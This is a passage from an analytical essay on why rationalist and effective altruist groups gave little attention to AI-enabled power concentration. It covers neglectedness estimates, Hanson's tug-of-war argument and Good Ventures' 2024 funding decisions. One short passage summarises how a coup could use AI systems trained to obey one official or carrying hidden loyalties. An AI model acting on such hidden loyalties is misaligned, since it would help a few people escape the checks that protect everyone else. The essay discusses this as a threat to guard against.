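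He had considered the danger of one person taking control. He ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome and a world where rival groups with advanced technology race to expand as the second worst. He wrote that one bad result of such a race would be a large part of the galaxy "permanently under the control of a single (digital) person", meaning a mind that runs on a computer and can copy itself. Countries that suspected each other of planning this might attack early to prevent it, so fear of a takeover could cause a war, much as Critch says the early rationalists expected.

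Karnofsky's essay is evidence of a choice of emphasis, but not of a policy of silence, since he published the whole argument, including the part about permanent rule by one person. He put "serious weight" on both frames and was unsure which was more useful. He thought much depended on how hard alignment would be, and specialists disagreed widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, some thought there was less than a 5 per cent chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future, while others put it above 95 per cent. Someone near the top of that range could reasonably think that arguing about who controls AI was a waste of scarce time, even if they had no dislike of politics.

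Still, the two frames make one position easy to miss. People in the competition frame ask which group should lead, and people in the caution frame try to slow everyone down. Someone who wants to stop any group from escaping all checks, including a group they like, doesn't quite fit either frame. Karnofsky comes close to this position when he asks which governments are least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, and answers that there are none he feels great about. But he asks this under the heading of competition, so a reader who had learned to distrust that frame could easily have dismissed the question too.

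### Christiano's choice

Christiano's reply to Critch is the clearest first-hand statement of a deliberate choice. He wrote that spending little time on how to shift the balance of power was, for him, "an explicit decision to prioritize win-wins", especially reducing the chance of disasters in which nobody gets what they want. Misalignment is such a disaster because the AI's owners lose along with everyone else. He acknowledged that his view was somewhat unpopular among AI researchers with moral concerns.

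He wanted to protect alignment as a separate project that might need a lot of investment. In his experience, arguments about who should have power derail conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussion of how conflict works does. He said there was strong social pressure outside the community to turn any discussion of alignment into such an argument, and that academics and companies were finding it harder to resist.

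Christiano also denied that his colleagues ignored competing interests. He said most people agreed at once that such interests might lead companies to fail to align their systems, and often made the argument themselves. They resisted when somebody treated "who" as the more important question and seemed "eager to get started on the fighting".

As part of this defence, he roughly estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the community's work, compared with under 2 per cent of NeurIPS 2020, was on game theory between AI systems, ways to align a system with several principals, procedures for reaching agreements, and designs that would let one organisation reassure another. He added that the communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment. They did this work even though many members expected a single system or project to dominate the most important period, an expectation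 he mostly did not share.

However, the two percentages are shares of different totals. NeurIPS publishes well over a thousand papers a year, so 2 per cent of them could still have been more work than 20 per cent of a small community's output. The estimate is better evidence of what the community cared about than of how much it produced.

It answers part of Critch's charge, but it leaves open who holds power in a world of many AI systems. Bargaining research usually assumes two or more parties, each strong enough that the others need its agreement. A would-be ruler with an obedient AI army needs nobody's agreement, and none of Christiano's listed topics is directly about how the other parties lost their bargaining strength.

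Christiano's priority also ranks AI-enabled power concentration below misalignment almost by definition, because in a successful coup the person who takes over does get what they want. Nothing in his comments suggests that he thinks a coup would be harmless, and he says he is sympathetic to work on the balance of power. But he thinks the altruistic case for one more person working on shared problems is stronger. When asked, he openly gave this considered reason for doing less work on power concentration.

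### The fear that warnings will backfire

80,000 Hours retains much of the old caution in its current profile of power concentration. It calls the subject "spicy" and warns that work on it could give power-seekers ideas, set off a scramble for power, or lead people who stand to gain from concentrated power to organise against safeguards.

The profile also says that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. It calls the area "a bit of a minefield" and suggests that anyone without good judgement on such matters, or access to someone who has it, should probably work on something else. It advises those who do take it on to choose work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits of AI systems, over detailed studies of how a takeover could happen.

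Some of these fears are stronger than others. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company probably doesn't need to read on a careers website that AI could bring power. People who would build safeguards are more likely to need the warning, so silence may hurt the defenders more than the attackers. The fear of a scramble is more serious, because one could start even if nobody learned a secret, as long as each side believed the others were about to act.

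80,000 Hours evidently decided that explaining a good deal publicly was worth the risk. Its profile describes how someone could stage a military coup by hacking, or by using AI systems that are trained to obey one official or that pass hidden loyalties from each generation to the next. The profile illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI, which 80,000 Hours says is not meant to represent any real organisation.

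The organisation advises most people only to bear the risk in mind, partly for fear of backfire and partly because the field is so young that few jobs exist and nobody knows which measures work. It also tells people who are well placed to help that doing so is "pretty likely" to be their best option, which it would not do if it wanted to keep the issue quiet.

### Public silence and private work

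A good reason for public silence does not explain a lack of private research. Someone who thinks a danger is too sensitive to discuss openly has more reason to study it privately, since researchers who work in the open can't. If the early rationalists were following a strategy, there should have been memos, closed workshops or people assigned to the problem.

The available testimony is evidence against a deliberate choice. Critch writes that more than one LessWrong reader told him, in private and in good faith, that worlds with many AI systems and many owners were unimportant, or that the researchers who cared about them reasoned badly. Someone keeping a strategic silence would have told him that the subject mattered but that he should not publish on it. Critch suspects that readers took the silence as a sign that the topic couldn't matter much, since a community that cares so much about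 clear thinking was ignoring it. If the silence was meant to hide an important question, it would have led the community's own members to think the question was minor.

After Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI did enormous harm, LessWrong members also debated whether to discuss such things in public, in a 2021 thread titled *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One commenter had previously held back, acting as though "a benevolent conspiracy" had worked out which conversations would influence AI politics for the better. The commenter had come to doubt that the conspiracy existed, and said that the community had no working private forums that kept a record and spanned organisations. Another still opposed public discussion, thinking it would change nothing and could start a culture war. A third, who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years, favoured open debate even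 though the subject had often made them anxious.

The thread is a small sample and concerns one company. But the first commenter's story suggests how the strategy could have failed. People stayed quiet because they trusted that someone better informed was handling the matter, and perhaps nobody was. Division of labour can fail in the same way. A commenter on Critch's post agreed that power dynamics were important but had chosen to work on aligning AI with a single entity. He left the rest to others, such as the governance group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That is sensible as long as enough of them have taken on the problem he left.

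Outsiders can't easily see private work, so this evidence can't rule it out. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, and that more money was available privately. This shows that there was some private activity by 2025, but not whether there was any in the 2010s.

### When the reason lapsed

Critch argues that the original reason for silence no longer applied by the time he wrote: "That ship has now sailed." OpenAI and DeepMind were already rivals, and the American and Chinese governments had already declared AI important. Avoiding the subject on LessWrong would not change either fact, and a blog post could no longer alert powerful people to AI's importance. He allows that the rationalists might have been right to worry earlier, or that competition was bound to come and it had been "hubristic"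 to think they could prevent it.

One commenter found even this too generous, writing that it had been "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would probably shape how AI developed, and that trying to ignore it was a dangerous mistake. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point in his message, admitting that Musk may only have moved the odds of cooperation from practically zero to practically zero, in which case the silence achieved little. But even if the strategy failed or rested on an error, it could still be the real reason people behaved as they did.

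What happened after it failed is harder to explain as strategy. Critch thinks the defensive reaction against questions about who controls AI survived through inertia, and he still met it in 2021, more than five years after OpenAI's founding. People who joined later could pick up the reaction without hearing the reason for it, so for them it would have been a habit rather than a choice. Some members seem to have had both the habit and reasons of their own. In a comment on the LessWrong post *The Dial of Progress*, one member gives "genuine reasons" to be wary of mass movements against AI, because they are hard to aim and may polarise the debate, but also grants that LessWrong users may be biased against mainstream politics in ways that do harm.

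By 2024 there was also a strategic case for speaking up. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argued that outsiders already saw the AI safety community as seeking power, because it raised large sums, sought influence in governments and tried to keep some research and models from being released. Its members had also helped found three of the leading AI companies. Ngo expected struggles over AI to grow anyway as more people came to see control of it as a form of power. He argued that work to inform the public or keep power from becoming too concentrated was much less likely to look like a bid for control. On this view, avoiding the subject meant giving up one of the best ways to earn trust.

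A later commenter on Ngo's post disagrees, arguing that American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent, so AI safety advocates have to trade publicity against polarisation, and that Ngo underestimated how hard this would be to avoid. The objection partly resembles the early rationalists' fear, although they worried about a fight between the companies and states that might build AI rather than between political parties.

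## Did neglectedness estimates decide the matter, or excuse it?

According to the neglectedness account, one more person working on the problem would have added very little, because courts, parliaments, newspapers and campaign groups already guarded against abuses of power. The ITN framework can be used to check how much that conclusion depends on the numbers used, and it depends mostly on who counts as working on the problem.

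### The formula

80,000 Hours writes the ITN framework as three ratios:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

These are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good that one extra person does.

The number of people already at work enters through neglectedness, because one new person enlarges a field of N people by 1/N. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns probably diminish logarithmically, which means that every doubling of the workforce solves about the same share of the problem. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 then achieves about as much as going from 10 to 20. So the value of one more person is roughly

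importance × tractability ÷ N

If two problems are equally tractable, the comparison comes down to importance divided by the number of people already working on each.

The numbers in this example are invented. Misalignment has an importance of 10, and 1,000 people work on it. Power concentration has an importance of 4. Forty people work on it if we count only AI specialists, and 100,000 do if we count everyone who defends checks on power.

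| Problem | Importance | Workers | Importance ÷ workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Power concentration, AI specialists only | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Power concentration, all defenders of checks on power | 4 | 100,000 | 0.00004 |

By the narrow count, one more person working on power concentration does ten times as much good as one more working on misalignment, but by the broad count they do 1/250 as much.

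Using the broad count breaks 80,000 Hours' own rule that importance and neglectedness should be assessed for the same problem. The 100,000 people in that count also deal with bribery, vote-rigging and ordinary coups, so the importance score should rise with the headcount. That score would have to reach 1,000, a hundred times misalignment's, for the two problems to tie. General defence of democracy would probably still rank below misalignment, but that doesn't show whether anyone should join the forty.

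To avoid this confusion, 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", meaning work by people who are consciously trying to solve the problem. It treats everyone else's contribution as lowering tractability. If judges and constitutional lawyers already do most of what anyone can do about AI-enabled coups, then doubling the number of specialists from forty to eighty won't solve much. In the example, power concentration loses its lead once its tractability falls below a tenth of misalignment's.

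The comparison depends on what share of the general defenders' work also protects against AI-enabled power grabs. The two problems tie if the share is about 0.36 per cent, equivalent to 360 extra specialists. At 0.1 per cent, power concentration comes out ahead by nearly three to one, and at 1 per cent misalignment comes out ahead by almost as much. Nobody could estimate the share to within a factor of ten, so two people could do the calculation correctly and disagree completely about whether the field is crowded.

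### Pulling the rope sideways

The economist Robin Hanson gave a general reason to stay away from crowded political issues in *Policy Tug-O-War*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The economics site Econlib (2007) quoted the post that May, about three months after Yudkowsky's mind-killer essay appeared.

Hanson pictures all possible policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Political debate uses very few of them, such as the overall tax rate or the abortion rate. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension could explain 85 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson thinks this has more to do with how people form coalitions than with policy itself, because many neglected dimensions also greatly affect people's welfare. One reader objected that nobody had defined what the single dimension measures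 or shown that it predicts future votes. That objection does not undermine Hanson's advice, which only requires that debate be narrow.

Hanson compares the main dimensions of policy to ropes in a tug-of-war. People who want to belong to a side pick a rope and pull. He argues that people who want to improve policy should pull the rope sideways, because few will bother to resist, and few will have considered such moves, so improvements are easier to find. On the main dimensions, one more person has little effect and little reason to believe they know better than the other team which way to pull. On taxes, for example, Hanson would leave the overall rate and the share paid by the rich where they are, and ask instead whether governments should tax leisure as well as labour, or tax height or beauty. He admits that these proposals attract less support, because listeners try to work out which side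 a proposal favours and suspect disloyalty when they can't.

In Hanson's argument, neglectedness and nonpartisanship go together. A contested issue already has many people working on it, so it scores badly on the ITN framework, and a nonpartisan group won't take a side on it. Someone who declines to work on it has two reasons that nearly always apply together, and may not know which one persuaded them.

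The idea spread among rationalists and effective altruists. *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, a later post, describes it as having become "a sort of inspiring slogan". One EA Forum member used it to propose that the movement make being apolitical an official virtue. The member argued that a group that pulls sideways makes no enemies and is more likely to be right, since a goal that half the country thinks is bad may well be bad. As an example, the member said that nobody would filibuster handing out malaria nets. But an issue can stay out of partisan conflict for years and then become part of it. In 2025 the US government cut foreign aid heavily, and another forum user called the cuts probably the biggest event in global health this decade.

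Dividing a problem's importance by the number of people working on it makes sense in a field like medicine, where those people have already taken the best opportunities. In a political contest, many of them are working against each other, and the value of one more person depends on how close the contest is. The formula counts opponents as if they were on the same side. A newcomer to a close election has a tiny chance of changing the result, but the stakes may be large enough to make up for it. So even in party politics, crowding alone doesn't show that another person's work has little value.

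Hanson's argument favours work on AI-enabled power concentration. Neither American party was campaigning in 2015 on how to test an AI model for hidden loyalties, so working on such tests was a clear example of what he calls pulling sideways. The best reply also comes from Hanson, who predicts that people will project any position onto the familiar political dimensions. They might therefore have heard a proposal for such tests as an attack on big companies or on the government of the day. But that worry about people's reactions has nothing to do with how many people were already working on the problem.

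### Estimates that people published

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, made an early comparison in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a quick first look at the subject. Open Philanthropy, which began as a GiveWell project, has the same analysis on its own site. GiveWell separated loss of control of an AI system from the risks of governments or others using AI as a weapon or for social control. This second class includes governments using AI to sift surveillance data or run their armies, but it is wider than AI-enabled power concentration because it also includes terrorist cyberattacks and threats to nuclear deterrence.

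The analysts believed that the most active organisations, such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had not made this class of risk a major focus, and that it had received less analysis and debate. But they thought these risks were "potentially as important as the risks related to loss of control". Dario Amodei, then an adviser to the project and working at the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese company Baidu, suggested that the military uses of advanced AI might be among its most understudied and serious risks, and among the hardest to address. GiveWell listed the relative size of the two dangers as a question for further investigation.

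The analysts thought the risks from misuse were possibly equal in importance, more neglected, and perhaps less tractable. They can't have passed over the subject because they thought too many people were working on it.

80,000 Hours also had a chance to notice the gap. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, which announced an early version of the organization's AI profile, called work on the risks "mostly neglected", with funding well under $10 million a year. That estimate covered both misuse and accidents, since the article named both as dangers. But the article described the main opportunity as research to keep an AI system's goals in line with human intentions, which mostly concerns accidents.

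80,000 Hours did pay attention to political risks. It compiled an older list of possible top priorities with six advisers, and included great power conflict, surveillance, stable totalitarianism and safeguarding liberal democracy. It wrote that "a great deal of effort" already went into safeguarding liberal democracy and that it wasn't sure how to improve on this. It raised no such concerns about stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time, and asked for more research on it.

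A forum user called Elskivi later asked where to find material on several of these subjects. Arden Koehler, the 80,000 Hours website director, replied that there wasn't much, because safeguarding democracy, totalitarianism and malevolent leaders were mostly "even more neglected" than AI safety, at least from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to future generations. So staff at one organisation described the defence of democracy both as the subject of a great deal of effort and as more neglected than AI safety. Both descriptions were reasonable, because the first covers everyone who protects democracy and the second covers only the few who do it for the sake of the distant future.

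80,000 Hours has published two main versions of its profile of stable totalitarianism. In the earlier one, *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2022), Benjamin Hilton discussed surveillance, lie detection and AI as technologies that could keep such a regime in power. 80,000 Hours knew of no one working on the risk full-time and called the area "highly neglected", but it rated the problem "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. The economist Bryan Caplan had estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Hilton thought the risk of a truly perpetual regime was much lower.

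Stephen Clare rewrote the profile two years later as *Stable totalitarianism* (2024). 80,000 Hours still knew of nobody working entirely on the problem, and gave it the same rating. Clare puts the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent, by multiplying a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. Clare cites this low likelihood as the only reason to think the problem might not be among the most important in the world.

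Clare also notes that the count depends on the definition. Think tanks and research institutes that protect democracy probably spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on related work. But other countries would also suffer from a totalitarian superpower, so perhaps a large part of NATO's military spending, almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, should count too. Clare concedes that if even a small fraction of that money is well spent, one more person working on the problem looks much less useful. But Clare thinks almost none of these institutions pay attention to the specific ways technology could make a dictatorship permanent.

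A rough calculation shows how much these choices mattered. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk from August 2022, Hilton estimated that about 300 people and $50 million were devoted to reducing the worst risks. 80,000 Hours normally assumes that even an obscure problem attracts at least $1 million. If direct work on stable totalitarianism received only that much, the problem was about 50 times as neglected as AI risk. If the two outcomes were equally bad and equally hard to prevent, AI risk would then rank higher only if its probability was above about 15 per cent, 50 times Clare's 0.3 per cent estimate for stable totalitarianism. If the $10 million to $100 million of related work also counts, neither problem is clearly more neglected, and AI risk might rank higher at any probability much above 0.3 per cent.

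The comparison mixes figures from different years, so it's only a rough guide. But it suggests a sincere person could put AI risk first on either count if they thought an AI catastrophe was quite likely. That result depends largely on the low estimate for totalitarianism, which partly reflects a strict definition under which a regime that held power for thirty years and then fell wouldn't qualify.

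The figures for AI-enabled power concentration itself came later. 80,000 Hours' first profile of the subject, *AI-enabled power grabs*, asked for "much more work" but didn't estimate how many people were working on it. The current profile gives the estimate mentioned in Section 1, a few dozen people, and adds that even fewer work on the problem full-time. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which would make misalignment roughly 20 to 40 times as crowded.

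### Signs of an excuse

Someone who used crowding as a rationalisation would probably estimate it only after making the decision it was supposed to explain, and would keep the same conclusion when the estimate changed. They would also apply the standard to subjects they wanted to avoid but not to subjects they liked.

ITN estimates of neglectedness came too late to have shaped the rationalists' early choice of problem. Yudkowsky had put misalignment first by 2004, but Holden Karnofsky developed the ITN framework around 2013, and GiveWell's analysis followed in 2015. The rationalists may still have had an informal sense that politics was crowded. People who explicitly cite crowding as a reason to stay out of politics tend to have written later, and about party politics. Birnbaum's case for abstention, for example, dates from 2024 and concerns popular political issues.

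Effective altruists published estimates before power concentration rose up their lists, but those estimates suggested that the problem was neglected, so a belief that it was already well covered can't explain why they gave it little attention. GiveWell thought in 2015 that the misuse of AI had received less analysis than loss of control, and 80,000 Hours called stable totalitarianism highly neglected in 2022. Neglectedness doesn't look like an excuse either, because 80,000 Hours openly attributed the lower rating to a low likelihood and a shortage of good opportunities.

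The shortage of opportunities is somewhat circular, though. Under the formula, an empty field should attract people, but a field with nobody in it has no jobs for a careers adviser to recommend, and Hilton admitted to not being sure what work on AI-enabled totalitarianism would look like.

Between 2022 and 2024, the known number of people working full-time on stable totalitarianism stayed at zero, and the problem's rating didn't change either. By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours could count a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and it ranked the problem among its highest priorities. The problem rose in priority as more people worked on it, the opposite of what we would expect from neglectedness alone. The comparison is imperfect because the two profiles define their problems differently. The most likely explanation is that opinions about the danger changed. 80,000 Hours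 now describes some of the mechanisms behind power concentration as "decently likely", and a large rise in importance would easily outweigh a modest rise in the number of workers. That is a legitimate reason to change a ranking, but it means that neglectedness had little influence on the ranking in either direction.

### Is politics saturated?

The clearest objections based on crowding appear in the comments on *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an August 2025 post that asked for more political analysis. One reader wrote that the post argued that politics was important, but not that it was neglected or tractable. Another pointed to the enormous amounts of money, lobbying and attention that Americans already devote to politics, and called it "a pretty saturated field". These comments come from a few forum users, so they show that people make the argument but not how many believe it.

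A third user replied that ITN didn't fit the post's argument, which was that effective altruists should take political context into account when they analyse and research their existing causes. The post hadn't proposed politics as a new cause to rank alongside malaria or AI. The user also thought it made no sense to treat everything political as one cause area and score it.

The reply seems right, because the number of campaign strategists in Washington has little bearing on the value of the first person to ask what an election would do to a particular aid programme. Such analysis can also be quick. In about September 2024, after an hour or two of research, another participant in the thread estimated that a victory for Kamala Harris would mean roughly $16 billion more for international aid over a presidential term. The estimate assumed that Harris would spend as Joe Biden had and that Donald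 Trump would return to his earlier levels. The participant hadn't foreseen the specific cuts of 2025, but thought that some planning for large ones might have kept more of an American HIV programme running. Others in the thread doubted that anyone could have prevented the cuts, which is a question about tractability.

The same reasoning applies to power concentration. Thousands of people try to get presidents elected or removed, but very few study whether a president could use military AI to stay in office after losing. Anyone who says the first group makes the second unnecessary is making the mistake in the bottom row of the table above.

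There is more room for disagreement about elections, where the saturation argument is strongest. One commenter noted that the leading EA funder was among the ten largest donors in the 2024 US election cycle, and suspected that even the movement's full effort couldn't have changed the result. Another participant, who had worked on estimates of the effect of donations, thought they were probably competitive with many of the best alternatives and said that acquaintances in electoral politics had repeatedly found surprising opportunities. The thread contains only a few of the numbers needed to settle the matter.

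The movement's largest donors spent heavily on elections, the most crowded kind of politics, while ordinary members argued on the forum that politics was too crowded to discuss. These were different people, so nobody was necessarily being inconsistent, but the crowding argument evidently didn't deter the largest donors. When effective altruists went into AI policy, they sensibly compared themselves with the few people working on AI safety law, not with every lobbyist in Washington. They could have made the same kind of comparison for AI-enabled power grabs.

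80,000 Hours was more consistent. It acknowledged that considerable work already existed on great power conflict, but kept the subject on its list of possible top priorities because much of that work wasn't aimed at preventing the worst outcomes. It kept liberal democracy on the same list despite the "great deal of effort" devoted to it, and identified voting reform and election security as relatively neglected areas. It placed migration restrictions on a lower list and warned that the subject "faces strong opposition and so carries political risk". Someone looking for a respectable excuse to avoid migration would have called it crowded instead of openly describing the opposition.

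### Judgements nobody wrote down

People decide how to spend most of their time without writing an estimate, and they can do so sincerely. MIRI, with revenue of about $1.2 million in 2014, couldn't research every subject it declined to work on, and anyone could see that governments spent vastly more on restraining abuses of power than on misalignment. Hanson's argument had also been public since 2007, so a reader who avoided contested issues because of it was acting on a reason stated well before the decision, even without calculating anything.

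The informal judgement has a better version than "politics is crowded". 80,000 Hours suggests asking who would step in if you didn't, and it expects problems to be unfairly neglected when other people don't value what is at stake, with future generations as its main example. But almost everyone objects to living under a dictator. Somebody in 2012 might reasonably have expected judges, generals and voters to notice the threat of an AI-enabled coup in time, but nobody outside a small community to notice misalignment.

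That would be a forecast about future effort, so a count of current workers can't refute it. Clare makes a similar forecast, estimating a low chance of a successful takeover partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist. The forecast is weak because resistance has to start before the technology makes it useless. In 2015, GiveWell considered the same worry about AI safety as a whole, that other people would do the important work once the danger came closer. Its answer, which applies equally well to power concentration, was that a mature research effort can take a long time to build and might need to exist years before advanced AI does.

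An unwritten judgement that the field is crowded is also easy to revise when someone points out that the problem is much narrower than politics. Anyone who still calls the field crowded after that needs another reason. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy are a harder case, because their analysts had already looked at a narrower problem and found it less studied and possibly as important. Open Philanthropy later marked the analysis as out of date, and its staff may have changed their minds about the size of the risk or how much anyone could do about it. They are unlikely to have decided that the field was crowded, since seven years later Hilton still didn't know of anyone working full-time on stable totalitarianism.

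## How far funders' fear for their reputation explains it

The staff of Open Philanthropy looked for projects, assessed them and recommended the best to Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, which usually paid for the grants. So when Open Philanthropy's analysts concluded in 2015 that the misuse of AI was understudied, work on it would be funded only if they found a project worth recommending and the donors were willing to be associated with it. Concern for reputation could have stopped a grant at either step.

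For years the donors seem to have approved grants almost automatically. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, says Good Ventures almost never rejected a recommendation. He also says that, until late 2023, Open Philanthropy staff told him it would be very strange for them to turn down a project that most of them considered much better value than an average grant. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handles AI governance and policy, disputes the second claim, saying staff often disagreed about AI grants and never decided them by majority vote.

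The foundation's tax filings, listed in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, show $7.94 billion in assets and $377 million in expenses for 2024. Habryka's estimate is higher, at about $600 million given each year on Open Philanthropy's advice. Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony, and the forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, to one. It argues that Coefficient Giving is the main or only funder in some fields, such as farm animal welfare. AI safety is better off because, according to the post, it has several other funders.

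A dominant funder can shape a field without rejecting any applications. Suppose a policy institute gets most of its budget from Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Its director is considering two projects: a test of whether AI models help people make biological weapons, and a study of how a president could use military AI to escape control by Congress. She has heard that the donors dislike controversy, and she has twelve salaries to pay. She will probably propose the first project and drop the second, and Open Philanthropy will never learn that she considered it. The case is invented, but it shows why a list of rejected applications would undercount the effect of a funder's preferences.

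### The 2024 exits

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes". These narrow areas within its larger programmes made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. Five per cent is about $19 million a year if the tax figure is the right base, or $30 million on Habryka's estimate. The foundation said it had expanded quickly and stretched its leaders too thin, because each new area took up their time and energy. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and told the grantees losing funding that it was not a judgement on their work. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default.

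Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced the change on the EA Forum and apologised to the grantees. He also said his staff would now set a higher bar for grants that could take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. Controversial grants usually take more of a donor's attention than uncontroversial ones, so this rule would count against them in every field, including those Good Ventures had not left.

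Neither organisation published a list of the exits. Berger gave an example of a new field that Good Ventures would not enter: research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. A commenter listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing, but wasn't sure whether the last included gene editing in humans. Replying in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a staff member at the research group Rethink Priorities confirmed the exits from farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Funding in those areas had paid for much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. The staff member also estimated that the group had lost significant funding for work on digital minds, but called that estimate speculative.

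Habryka said the rationalist community was also on the list, and Moskovitz's own comments partly support this. Moskovitz thought the rationalists' habit of judging an idea separately from its associations, which they call decoupling, made room for fringe opinions. He wrote that he could not decide the community's norms but could control "whether I fuel it".

### What Moskovitz said about his reasons

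Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, so his comments under Berger's announcement now appear as anonymous, alongside those of other anonymous commenters. A stored copy of his forum profile lists several of the comments under his name, including the two most important here, on a chilling effect and on political retribution. The others are attributed to him because people replying to them address the writer as Dustin.

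In the thread, Habryka suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not believe in the work they were dropping. He also guessed that they had strong views on anything that could damage their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might hurt them. Moskovitz replied that he thought all of the work was valuable in expectation. He called the second guess "basically right", but thought the harm fell on the effective altruism movement as well as the couple.

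He then regretted agreeing and withdrew the remark, because readers had taken it to mean that he was protecting his image. He objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. Each controversial grant also used up his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, which were all scarcer than his money. He had not been confident that Open Philanthropy's judgement would spare him these burdens.

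Moskovitz gave "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of stress he accepted because he believed in the cause. His contrasting example was insect welfare, which he had long considered without being convinced that it deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. The worry about retribution therefore didn't stop the political work, but it made him less willing to spend effort defending other things.

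Moskovitz's experience in San Francisco shows how a small grant could become a political liability. Somebody in the thread proposed that Good Ventures set up an independent fund to make the odd or risky grants. Moskovitz said he had once suggested this, but his team had told him critics would blame him anyway. People in the city resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. The connection was a 2019 grant that Good Ventures had made, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years. Moskovitz said a public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

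Moskovitz had concerns besides his reputation. He did not want to find that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed, which would bother some donors even if nobody else found out. He also wrote that he had deferred to others about grants "for a really long time, until it became too much". A donor who stops deferring will cut some projects because they embarrass him and others because he doesn't believe in them, and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of cut apart.

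The donor's admission of a chilling effect is weaker than it sounds, because it relied on a critic's impression of Moskovitz's advisers. Habryka had described how people at Open Philanthropy felt after the change, and Moskovitz, who did not work from its office, replied that he trusted Habryka's impression more than his own. If that impression was right, he wrote, there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said this was not his aim and that he would try to reduce it. Neither man gave an example of a project that somebody had dropped out of caution.

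One commenter noted that the areas Good Ventures dropped had attracted little hostile press. Journalists had mostly criticised work on the risk of AI catastrophe, which Good Ventures was still funding, and the movement's links to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by a major EA donor, which collapsed in 2022. Moskovitz agreed that bad coverage would continue, but thought that a smaller target would get less of it. On that reasoning, a subject could lose its funding before anyone had attacked it, with no scandal to warn applicants.

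### Habryka's account and Muehlhauser's reply

In a longer account on a podcast, Habryka said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, Habryka said, even a good project had to carry an *obviously* low risk of embarrassment, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Such a rule would make research into AI-enabled coups harder to fund, because someone would have to persuade the donors that it was nonpartisan, and by Habryka's account the staff seldom had the chance.

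The podcast's hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided", and said neither they nor Habryka were happy about this. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead. Habryka also had a grievance against Open Philanthropy, which had stopped funding all of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong, and he believed the funder's overall effect on the world was harmful. In a written version of the argument, he warned that he was speculating about people who had reasons to hide what they were doing.

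Habryka's strongest political claim was that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in Democratic politics. He expected organisations to avoid Republicans so as not to lose their grants. Another commenter, who objected less than Habryka to playing politics, agreed that Open Philanthropy avoided right-leaning projects and was too worried about anything controversial. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy's reputation among journalists and policymakers was often poor anyway, so its caution had not achieved much.

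Muehlhauser responded to claims like these after the US election of November 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turns down most of the projects it sees, for many reasons, and that most outside guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. Often his team liked a project but thought another funder suited it better. His colleagues advised more than 20 other donors, and in the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to work on global catastrophic risks. Some of this went to organisations that Good Ventures had just dropped.

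Muehlhauser said that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, as were most of their contacts, so his team saw work with conservative audiences as "especially urgent and neglected" and regularly recommended it to several funders. When a reader asked whether Good Ventures was one of them, he confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the limits as fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. He also said that they had little practical effect, because his team had searched for such projects for years and found too few promising proposals, even though millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available.

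Muehlhauser had seen the decisions, and his reply refutes the sweeping version of Habryka's claim. But Habryka correctly identified a political limit that Muehlhauser's original post left out. A conservative group that read only the post would not have known that the largest donor was unwilling to fund some of what it might propose. Muehlhauser's statement that most guesses are wrong is also hard to check, because Open Philanthropy rarely explains its refusals. Moskovitz said he was choosing to be "less legible" because critics in the movement used whatever details he gave them in further attacks.

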